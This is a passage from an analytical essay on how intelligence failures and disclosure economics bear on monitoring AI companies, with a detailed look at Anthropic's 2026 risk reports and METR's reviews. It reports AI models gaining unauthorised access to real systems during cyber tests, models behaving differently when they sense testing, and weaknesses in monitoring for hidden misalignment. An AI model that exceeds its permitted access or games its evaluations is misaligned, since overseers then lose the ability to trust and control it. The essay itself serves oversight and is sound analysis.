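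The Iranian record also gives this side some support. On 29 January 1978 the State Department's daily summary reported that the Shah's Islamic opponents were in their strongest position since 1963, according to notes from the House report reproduced by CIE, an educational organisation. Kitchens thinks the subcommittee was not entirely fair to blame weak intelligence, since the government had considerable accurate information about major events. Byrne describes some good reporting on the religious opposition that may never have reached senior officials, partly because diplomats sent it in low-priority formats.

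Balzer goes further and argues that American policy was the main failure. By September 1978 intelligence was improving and dire reports were circulating, yet President Carter's administration never reconsidered its support for the Shah, so a few more reports would probably not have changed its policy.

This is a strong case, but it partly reflects how investigators work. They mostly read what is in an agency's files, so they can find a report that an analyst ignored but not a conversation that never took place. Devlin and Jervis excluded collection from their inquiry and examined only the information available to the analysts. They still noted several gaps in collection, but their method could not have shown that it was the main cause.

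The Israeli committee had a similar limit. It dealt only with the military's internal investigations and did not examine the military's dealings with other security agencies, so the Shin Bet, which was responsible for human sources in Gaza, was largely outside its scope. The committee also thought that the military had not yet adequately investigated how it had handled intelligence reports over the years. Its finding is good evidence that Israel had enough information to raise the alarm, but weaker evidence that better sources would have made no difference.

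Poor sources can also let a wrong belief persist. American analysts knew so little about ordinary Iranians that they had to guess at their views, and they seem to have guessed that most people appreciated the Shah's modernisation programme. Israeli officers could dismiss the invasion plan as a fantasy. They would have found it harder to dismiss three occasions on which Hamas almost invaded, although they had explained away much other evidence.

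Mistaken analysis can also cause a failure of collection. The CIA did not get the Italian rocket's specifications before the war because its analysts thought they already had the answer. Ansoff's surveillance and mentality filters interact in the same way, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to a failure.

Skewed or thin sources contributed to all of these failures, but none of the cases shows that better sources alone would have prevented the failure. Curveball is the strongest example, because the claim about mobile laboratories would have had almost no support without him. The tubes are the weakest, because the decisive facts were already available within the government. The commission thought that doubts about the wider question of Iraq's weapons would have lingered even with an agent among Saddam Hussein's closest advisers.

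According to the Wall Street Journal review, Jervis doubts that the agencies would have changed their Iraq assessment much even if policymakers had asked hard questions. The agencies' reading of Saddam's motives was wrong but far more plausible than the alternatives. In this view, the avoidable failure was their excessive certainty. Knowing how few independent sources they had should have made them less certain, though it might not have led them to the right answer.

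### Hindsight and missing cases

Four cases can't show how often skewed sources lead to failure. Governments rarely investigate when an agency uses narrow sources and gets the answer right, and there may be many such cases. Devlin and Jervis acknowledged that learning how much the lack of opposition contacts had hurt would require comparing Iran with similar countries where American intelligence had extensive contacts.

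Devlin and Jervis worried that postmortems give a misleading idea of which errors are common. Most postmortems deal with dangers that agencies failed to predict, so they make complacency look like the usual fault. Agencies may have raised just as many false alarms that nobody investigated. Devlin and Jervis therefore recommended studying false alarms and successes too. In 2002, for example, the memory of missing a real weapons programme in Iraq made analysts too ready to believe in one that didn't exist. A monitoring body that has just missed a serious AI risk could easily overreact in the same way.

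Hindsight is another problem for reviewers. They can read the documents in order and know what happened, while the original analysts received fragments, often late, and had deadlines to meet. Reviewers may also have a stake in the findings. Devlin acknowledged some responsibility for one of the unsuccessful papers he and Jervis were reviewing.

The people who correctly thought in 1978 that the Shah was in serious trouble were not necessarily better analysts. They had generally long considered him weak, and Devlin and Jervis suspected that many of them had wrongly predicted his fall before. Official American estimates in the late 1950s and early 1960s had also said that he probably could not survive. A monitoring body that chooses advisers because they foresaw the last disaster may end up with people who predict disasters all the time.

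Comparisons within a case avoid some of these problems. The consulates and the embassy in Iran were reporting on the same country at the same time, but they talked to different people. In India, American agencies warned of a test in 1995 and missed one in 1998, after the Indians had changed how they prepared. Each comparison is a single example with several possible explanations, but it is still better evidence about the effect of sources than the fact alone that an agency with poor sources failed.

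### Are AI companies anything like this?

AI companies are easier for outsiders to scrutinize than hostile states. They publish much about their models and sell access to many of them. Outsiders can test a claim about a released model by using it, whereas US officials could not inspect the laboratories Curveball described. Employees can resign and speak publicly, within the limits of their contracts, without fearing a secret police. Governments can also require disclosure, as California did in 2025 with SB 53, its transparency law for frontier AI developers.

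Deliberate deception is therefore a less likely explanation for gaps in what companies publish. A company might withhold a result because it is commercially valuable or would help attackers, or because nobody thought to write it up. American analysts treated Iraq's denials as further evidence that it was hiding weapons. Someone who reads every reassuring system card as a cover-up makes the same mistake, because nothing the company could publish would count in its favour.

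Some of the uncertainty about AI concerns things that nobody knows yet, rather than secrets. Jervis observed that secrets are rarely central to revolutions, since neither the rulers nor the rebels know where events are heading. Developers are in a somewhat similar position with models they have not yet built. A monitor with full access to a company would still have many questions that nobody inside could answer.

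The most important similarity is control over access. The Shah could limit whom the Americans met because they wanted his cooperation on other things. Similarly, a testing institute with no legal power to demand access needs the companies' goodwill to see models before release, which gives it a reason not to seek out critical employees without the companies' approval. Outsiders can't tell whether any institute has held back for this reason.

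AI companies can also learn what observers look for, and more easily than India could. India had to infer American methods partly from a diplomatic protest, while an AI company can often read a benchmark's tasks and scoring rules before it trains a model. Some models behave differently when a prompt hints that they are being tested, a problem that satellite analysts did not face.

Some test details may still be worth disclosing. The 1995 protest may have weakened American surveillance, but it also seems to have stopped a nuclear test, which may have been worth it. A regulator faces the same kind of choice when deciding whether to tell a company exactly how a model failed. The company could use the details to fix the underlying problem or merely to learn to pass the test, and without them it may do neither.

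Several lessons from the cases apply even when no one is hostile. One, from the Shah's restraint, is that monitors should ask whether they would see the same reassuring sign if the danger were growing. If a company would take emergency measures only in a severe crisis, the fact that it has taken none could mean that its model is safe or that a crisis is still in its early stages.

The Israeli case is a good argument for recording near misses. Suppose an engineer warns that a model may try to get around its safeguards, and six months pass without any harm. The warning looks wrong, but it was right if the model tried and failed. Without access to the company's logs, an outside monitor usually can't tell whether that happened.

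Monitors should also record the original source of each claim, so that if the claim is discredited they can correct everything that relies on it. This is tedious and would not have exposed Curveball by itself, but it would have shown readers how much depended on him.

The rocket specifications also suggest that when a monitoring body is confident a type of model can't do something dangerous, it should still spend a little time looking for a result that would prove it wrong. People tend to stop looking once they feel sure, which is when a quick check could prevent a serious mistake.

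The example of the Iranian consulates is a reason to talk to people outside the leadership. At an AI company, this might mean talking to the policy staff who deal with governments and also to engineers, contractors and customers. The latter group would not always be better informed, and some would have grievances, but they would be less likely to share all the leadership's assumptions.

Human sources vary in reliability. They include both Curveball, whose claims were false, and the defector who helped expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. A better guide to reliability is whether anyone can check what a source provides. When Hussein Kamil, the official who had run Iraq's efforts to hide its nuclear work, defected in 1995, international inspectors obtained many documents and pieces of equipment that they could examine themselves. Similarly, an AI company employee who can point investigators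 to a particular log or test result is more useful than one who can only describe a general danger.

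## How do missing and repeated reports distort a risk estimate?

In the American intelligence failure over Iraq, readers mistook several articles based on one source for independent pieces of evidence. Missing reports can also mislead, because people are easily reassured by silence even when the source would have stayed silent whether or not there was a risk. Simple probability theory shows how large these errors can be and whether they raise or lower the risk estimate.

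The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a news site reports that a company's unreleased model tried to copy itself to an outside server. If the site would run such a story 30% of the time when the claim is true and 10% when it is false, the story has a likelihood ratio of 3.

A monitoring body that had put the probability of this event at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, can now multiply those odds by the ratio of 3. This gives odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. A ratio below 1 would have lowered the probability, and a ratio of exactly 1 would have left it unchanged.

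CIA analysts experimented with this method decades ago. Jack Zlotnick argued in *A Theorem for Prediction* that evidence rarely proves a single hypothesis, but usually makes one more likely and another less so as it accumulates.

All the worked examples in this section use invented numbers.

### Ten reports or one?

Suppose ten news sites carry the story about the model, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If all ten investigated independently, the monitoring body can multiply its odds by 3 ten times, or by 59,049. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 6,561:1, a probability of over 99.9%. But if nine of the sites copied the tenth, the probability is only 25%, the same as after one report.

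The results differ because the likelihood ratio for each new report must be conditional on the earlier ones. A site that copies everything it sees elsewhere would have run the story whether or not it was true, so its report has a ratio of 1. If three sites had investigated independently and the other seven had copied them, the combined ratio would be 27 and the probability 75%. A site that repeats a story can still add some evidence if it checks the facts first and would have dropped the story had they been wrong.

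Often the body can't tell whether the sites copied one another. Suppose it thinks that ten independent investigations and one investigation with nine copies are equally likely, and that each investigation would lead to a story 90% of the time if the event had happened and 30% of the time if it had not. The probability that the event happened is then about 32%, far below the 62% or so that the body would get by averaging the estimates for the two cases, 99.9% and 25%. The average is too high because one mistaken site and nine copiers could easily produce ten matching false stories, which ten independent sites would almost never do.

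Where a claim started matters a great deal when estimating risk. More documents repeating Curveball's claims about Iraq would have added almost no evidence, because they would all have relied on the same source.

### Overlapping estimates

Sources can rely on the same evidence without copying one another. Suppose ten research groups estimate the length of the longest task a new model can complete. They use different methods but some of the same test results. If those results are misleading, all ten estimates will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

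Each group's error then has two parts, one that all the groups share and one of its own. Averaging the estimates partly cancels the groups' own errors, because some are positive and others negative, but it doesn't reduce the shared error.

To put a number on this, let σ² be the variance of each group's error, which is its average squared size if the errors average out to zero. Let r be the correlation between any two groups' errors. It equals the share of the variance that comes from the shared part, so the shared part has variance rσ² and each group's own part has variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging n estimates leaves the shared part as it was and divides the other by n:

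variance of the average = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The average of m fully independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of sources, m, is the number of independent sources that would carry as much information as the overlapping ones. For ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5, m is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

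| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 10 estimates | Effective number, 100 estimates | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If r is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates, a set of estimates is worth at most 1/r independent ones, however many it contains. With a correlation of 0.5, going from 10 estimates to 100 adds the equivalent of less than a fifth of an independent estimate. Adding a single estimate of the same quality, with errors uncorrelated with the others', would add a full independent estimate if the body combining them gave it enough weight.

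Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits like these for a more general model. They noted that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly when the sources' errors are positively correlated.

The simple formula assumes that all the estimates are equally reliable, that every pair has the same correlation and that the errors average out to zero. Real sources rarely meet these conditions exactly. One very accurate source can be more informative than dozens of poor ones, and ten groups may form two clusters that share data within each cluster but not between them. The formula also applies only to the plain average. That average captures all the information in the estimates about the quantity if the assumptions hold and the errors are jointly normal, meaning that any weighted sum of them follows a bell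 curve.

Under those conditions, the formula also covers cases between the two extremes in the news example. Suppose the ten reports were numerical measurements that all gave the same reading, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The combined ratio would be 3 to the power of about 1.8, or roughly 7.4, which would raise a 10% probability to about 45%.

### When silence is evidence

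The same arithmetic applies to missing reports. Suppose a monitoring body thinks there is a 20% probability that a company's model seriously damaged a customer's systems last year. It checks a public forum and finds no report of this. If the damage had happened, there is a 10% chance that someone would have reported it there. We also assume that nobody would have posted a false report.

The forum would therefore contain no report 90% of the time if the event had happened and 100% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio for finding no report is 0.9, which lowers the probability from 20% to about 18%. If the body instead found no report in a scheme that would record such an event 80% of the time, the ratio would be 0.2 and the probability would fall to about 5%.

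A body that treated the forum like the reporting scheme would underestimate the risk almost fourfold. American agencies made a similar mistake about Iraq's nuclear programme in 1990.

Silence from several channels can also be redundant evidence. If ten forums would each independently report the event 10% of the time, silence from all ten would reduce the probability to about 8%. But if they all depend on the same few engineers to speak up, their combined silence might be only slightly stronger evidence than silence from one.

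The effect of silence also depends on how long the body has waited. If the reporting scheme eventually records 80% of such events but only a quarter of those reports arrive within a week, a week without a report lowers the probability only to about 17%. To make these adjustments, the body needs to know how often a channel would report an event, which is hard because it requires estimating how many incidents go unreported.

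### When the source chooses what to report

Unlike a channel that reports accidents, a company that publishes its own test results would usually rather publish good news than bad, so its silence might mean the results were bad. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that, under certain conditions, silence is such a bad sign that nobody would choose it.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted the ones inside. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, buyers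 should assume that the box is empty.

Suppose AI companies privately learn their models' safety grades, from 1 to 5, with each grade equally common. If no company published its grade, readers would assume that each model was average, a 3. Companies with a 4 or 5 would then publish. The average among silent companies would fall to 2, so companies with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the average to 1.5, so companies with a 2 would also publish. Only companies with a 1 would have no reason to publish, and readers could infer their grade from their silence.

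Grossman considered whether this makes disclosure laws unnecessary. If the argument held for AI companies, a law such as SB 53 that requires them to publish information would add little to a law against lying.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in a model where a salesperson can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that any information the salesperson withholds is very unfavourable. Knowing this, the salesperson discloses everything.

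Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesperson reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a company ran 20 comparable safety tests and readers had time for only five, they should expect to see the best five and treat the fifth-best result as the upper limit for the other 15. Readers can do this only if they know that there were 20 tests.

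Full disclosure depends on strict conditions. According to *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, it fails mainly because disclosure may be costly or because the audience may not know whether the sender has any information.

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 analysis of costly disclosure, a manager publishes only results above some threshold, which rises with the cost of disclosing. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains that this cost can come from giving away information that competitors or others could use. Readers can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or good news that doesn't justify the cost.

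Suppose results are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing one lowers a company's value by 10 points. The company gains by publishing only if its result exceeds 20, because readers will value a silent company at 10, the average of the results from 0 to 20. If publishing lowers its value by 20 points, the threshold rises to 40. A company with a result of 35 would then stay silent, and readers who assumed the worst would underestimate its result.

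Zhu notes that the cost may fall over time, which could help explain why managers delay some announcements rather than withhold them permanently. A manager might also delay bad news in the hope that better news will soon offset it.

The second exception, usually credited to Ronald Dye, arises when outsiders don't know whether a manager has information to disclose. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and look like one with no news. Dye gave this as one explanation, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), for why managers withhold even information that would not affect their companies' future earnings.

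Suppose there is a 20% probability that a model has a dangerous ability. The company tests for it half the time, publishes the result if the model passes and stays silent if it fails. Silence is then twice as likely if the model has the ability, because the company publishes nothing about a safe model only when it hasn't tested it. Silence therefore raises the probability to about 33%. If the company tests 90% of the time, silence raises it to about 71%. If the company always tests, silence means the model certainly has the ability.

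Knowing whether a company has run a test can therefore be valuable even without the result. This fact is also much less sensitive than the result, so a company might agree to disclose it.

The models also assume that readers can check what a company says. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the world's best at treating ulcers. A test score is more like the diamond's weight, at least if outsiders can repeat the test, while a statement that a model's overall risk is very low is more like the doctor's claim. When buyers can't check quality but can see whether a product breaks down, Grossman argues that a warranty can substitute for disclosure, because offering one would be expensive for a seller of poor goods. Warranties might help with ordinary failures of AI systems, but no company could credibly promise to pay for a global catastrophe.

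### How people read silence in practice

Even when all the conditions for full disclosure hold, readers may not draw the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. In each round, a sender learned a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

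Reporting was free and receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, so neither Verrecchia's nor Dye's reason for silence applied. In theory, senders should report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should treat silence as a 1. A receiver who ignored the sender's motives would guess 3, the average of all five numbers.

Senders disclosed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. Senders who withheld low numbers had therefore correctly judged that receivers would be too generous, rather than simply misunderstanding the game.

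A laboratory game is much simpler than AI monitoring, and professional analysts may be more suspicious than the players were. But analysts may also get less feedback. If a system card omits a bad result, its readers may never find out, and so may never learn to be more sceptical.

### What the models leave out

To use the formula for overlapping sources, a body has to know how strongly the sources' errors are correlated. It could estimate this from their past errors, but for many frontier AI risks there are few past cases in which anyone knows the truth. With ten estimates, raising the assumed correlation from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the effective number from 5.3 to 1.8.

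De Kluyver, Carraway and Pessemier (1985) found in *Evaluating correlated outcomes and sources of new information* that different assumptions about correlation could lead to contradictory conclusions about the value of new information. They recommended stating the assumptions explicitly. A monitoring body could do this by giving its risk estimate for both a low and a high correlation.

Experts could also be asked to judge the correlation between sources' errors. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments in which people judged correlations somewhat better if they had experience with the quantities or training in the method. Averaging one person's answers from several methods also helped. But few people have much experience of how errors in AI risk sources are correlated, and the pattern could change as companies adopt new tests.

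Even skilled analysts have struggled to apply this kind of arithmetic to complicated situations. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* reports that CIA staff tried it on several problems and were less satisfied with their results on the Middle East, the most complex one, than with the others. They also had reservations about the method itself.

Every calculation above also starts with a specific claim, such as that a model has damaged a customer's systems. Grossman's buyers know that the box contains apples and only have to work out how many, whereas horizon scanners often don't know what kind of danger they are looking for. If nobody has thought of a particular danger, no company will have tested for it and no reporting form will have a category for it. Its absence from the reports is therefore almost no evidence that it doesn't exist, and a company that says nothing about it may have nothing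 to hide. Reading silence more sceptically would not help, because nobody would know which unreported danger to ask about.

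## What do AI companies' publications show, and what do they leave out?

AI companies publish three main kinds of document about risk. A system card usually comes out with a new model. In a risk report, a company covers several models together and argues that the danger from them is at some level, such as "low". Research papers describe particular methods or findings. Laws such as SB 53 require companies to publish some of this material, and the rest is voluntary. All three kinds contain information that outsiders could not get themselves, so a monitoring body that ignored them to avoid bias would know much less.

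### What only the company knows

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is unusually detailed. It describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of models, how it reviews a model before employees get access, and how its own argument might be wrong, for example because models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also covers Model 2, an unreleased system that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than its Claude Mythos 5.

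A company can also search its own logs. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and searched much more widely. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Outsiders could not have run this search and so far cannot repeat it.

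The fourth incident, from January 2026, is less reassuring because Anthropic's original search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed it. The company found the missing transcripts in August while assembling files to share with METR, the nonprofit evaluator. An outsider's request for records can therefore be useful before the outsider reads any of them, because it makes the company look in places it had skipped.

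Some of Anthropic's disclosures were embarrassing. A blogger's guide to the 186-page risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic did not notice the gap at the time, and later retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document, discusses a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. A company that cared only about its image would have left these problems out. Including them makes the rest of the report more credible, although readers can't tell how many similar problems Anthropic missed or chose not to mention.

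Data that only a company holds can still be poor evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on whether AI might take over AI research. METR (2026) noted that this section relied substantially on evidence only Anthropic held, including its own test suites, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of its staff. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

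### Two attempts to measure the gaps

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at what companies choose to study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that arise once people use a product, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, and invented facts.

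Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with these topics. The companies' safety research had increasingly concentrated on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company that studies its product's harms may hurt its sales or help someone sue it.

But the figure for the universities was hardly better, at 6%. Academics don't sell chatbots, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation for the universities' figure is that academics lack the data. Strauss and colleagues list what only the companies have: records of users' conversations, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data, and internal test results. If lack of data is the reason, monitors cannot fill the gap in company research by reading more academic research.

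Company papers are also cited more often. When Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, companies' generative AI papers had about 78 citations each and universities' had about 22. A topic that companies neglect may therefore look less important to a monitor than it is.

The study probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. A keyword search of abstracts will miss some relevant papers, and the researchers excluded system cards, where companies put some of their evidence on how people use and misuse models. The data also end before most of the long risk reports appeared.

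*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examines model cards, the shorter documents that developers post alongside their models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of 461,181 cards online in July 2024, 64,116 (14%) had a section related to risk. About 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the default template in place. After the researchers removed copies, 2,672 cards remained. They used a language model to extract the risks from these cards, then merged similar ones to produce a list of 2,863.

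The paper compared this list with the MIT Risk Repository, which contained 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, and the AI Incident Database, which had 869 incidents by January 2025, all compiled from media reports. Developers mostly wrote about technical problems such as bias, safety failures and model limitations, which accounted for over half of the harms in the incident database. Researchers emphasized governance, effects on society and threats to human agency more, which together accounted for less than 15% of those harms. Both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in real incidents.

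So the developers who wrote anything came closer to the recorded harms than the researchers did, which is some evidence against the idea that developers' documents are the least useful source. But Rao and colleagues compared both groups with a news-based list of past events, and someone who worries about AI undermining human control would not expect such a list to include it.

Hugging Face hosts models by hobbyists as well as large companies, so the blank templates are weak evidence about how OpenAI or Anthropic writes a system card. The study is better evidence that requiring developers to fill in a risk section does not by itself produce information about risk.

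### Models that never leave the building

Both studies examined developers' published documents, mostly about models that people could already use. Developers also deploy models internally, meaning that they use them inside the company before or instead of releasing them publicly. Such a model usually has no system card, and no outside customer can report a problem with it.

An unreleased AI model could still be dangerous. Staff may give it access to valuable code and large amounts of computing power, a thief could steal it, and it may help build its successor. A company that tests a model carefully the week before launch may already have been using it for months. METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing before release is not an adequate basis for managing risk.

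Risk reports that cover unreleased models reduce this blind spot but do not remove it. Anthropic's August report described the situation as of 15 July, so its information was a month old when outsiders could first read it. This delay matters because a newer model could already be in use by the time a report is published.

OpenAI gave an example of the delay on 6 October 2026, when it released more than 700 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. According to *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one expert who had worked on the conjecture for years said the proof used a completely new construction. Outsiders could not have discovered the extent of this ability by testing OpenAI's products, because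 the model had not been released. Producing that many manuscripts presumably took a while, so OpenAI must have known what the model could do before the public did, though it is unclear how long before.

Mathematics is also an easy case, because a company has strong reason to publicize a famous proof and mathematicians can check it without seeing the model. If the same model had turned out to be very good at deceiving its testers, the company would have had less reason to announce it, and outsiders would have had no proof to check.

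### Misalignment in Anthropic's August report

The best way to find what a company's publication omits is to compare it with the underlying evidence, as METR did twice for Anthropic's August risk report.

One section of that report deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as "low", up from "very low" in February. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if it is wrong about that.

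In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

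Someone who had read only the public report would have agreed with METR about the level of risk, but would probably have been wrong about what was keeping it low. They would have thought that several protections were in place, so that if one failed the others would still hold. METR was instead relying mostly on the models' limited capabilities, a protection that weakens with each new generation. The two explanations imply the same level of risk in July 2026 but quite different levels in 2027.

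The review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on the internal report, so they would not have seen a problem that Anthropic had not recorded there. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

### The pace of research at Anthropic

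METR's second project went much deeper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asked how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team did not try out the unreleased models itself. (A later section deals with what assessors can learn from this kind of access.)

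Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with clear instructions and gradable results) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

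The August report had given a milder impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

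The public wording was true and reflected Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the uncertainty. That omission would be allowed under the rule in Grossman's example of an apple seller, who may be vague but may not lie.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the reason. Readers of the public report would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that Anthropic was still below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible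 that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in this assessment.

Anthropic's position then changed quickly. Cotra reports that in early November it told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version of the same filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A monitor that read only safety documents would have missed this change because it was disclosed in a filing about selling shares.

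METR's estimate is very uncertain. According to Brinsa, a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, and it gives figures from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. Lorica reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when the same analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

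Outsiders can't resolve much of this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra, the public version omits even the reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR itself thought ideal.

Including the unreleased models visibly changed the part of the analysis that anyone can check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores are consistent with Claude Mythos being a single jump and progress otherwise continuing at its earlier pace. Once the internal models are added, that explanation no longer fits, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who tracked only released models could therefore have missed the trend even if they read every score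 correctly.

### Which way does the error run?

In both of METR's comparisons, the public report was more reassuring than the fuller evidence, as critics of company sources would predict. This is not strong confirmation, because METR made both comparisons using the same document. Anthropic is also not a typical company, since METR called the access it received unprecedented, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Outsiders cannot tell whether the gap is larger at companies that give outsiders no access.

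However, someone who believed the companies' statements would have predicted METR's finding better than someone who discounted them as hype. The finding did not surprise Mowshowitz, because it agreed with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying all along. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

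Companies have reasons to exaggerate some findings and play down others. Fast progress attracts investors, while reporting that a model has crossed a safety threshold may bring obligations and bad press. Applying one correction to everything a company publishes therefore seems wrong. A horizon scanner might reasonably trust, at least roughly, a company's claim that its models are improving quickly, but be more sceptical of its claim that its monitoring works.

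### The case for withholding

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That argument suits Anthropic, but it may also be right. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing how to achieve it could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure.

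Security and the risk of misuse can be even better reasons to withhold details. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

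It is hard to see how the companies could responsibly have published more, since a full account would have helped attackers before anyone had time to replace the vulnerable systems. The statement still told the public that the problem existed and what to do about it. Readers also didn't have to take the companies' word for everything. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

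The episode is also a clear case of officials knowing about an ability before other monitors did. Until that week, a research institute or a smaller government could have read every published system card without learning that unreleased models had it.

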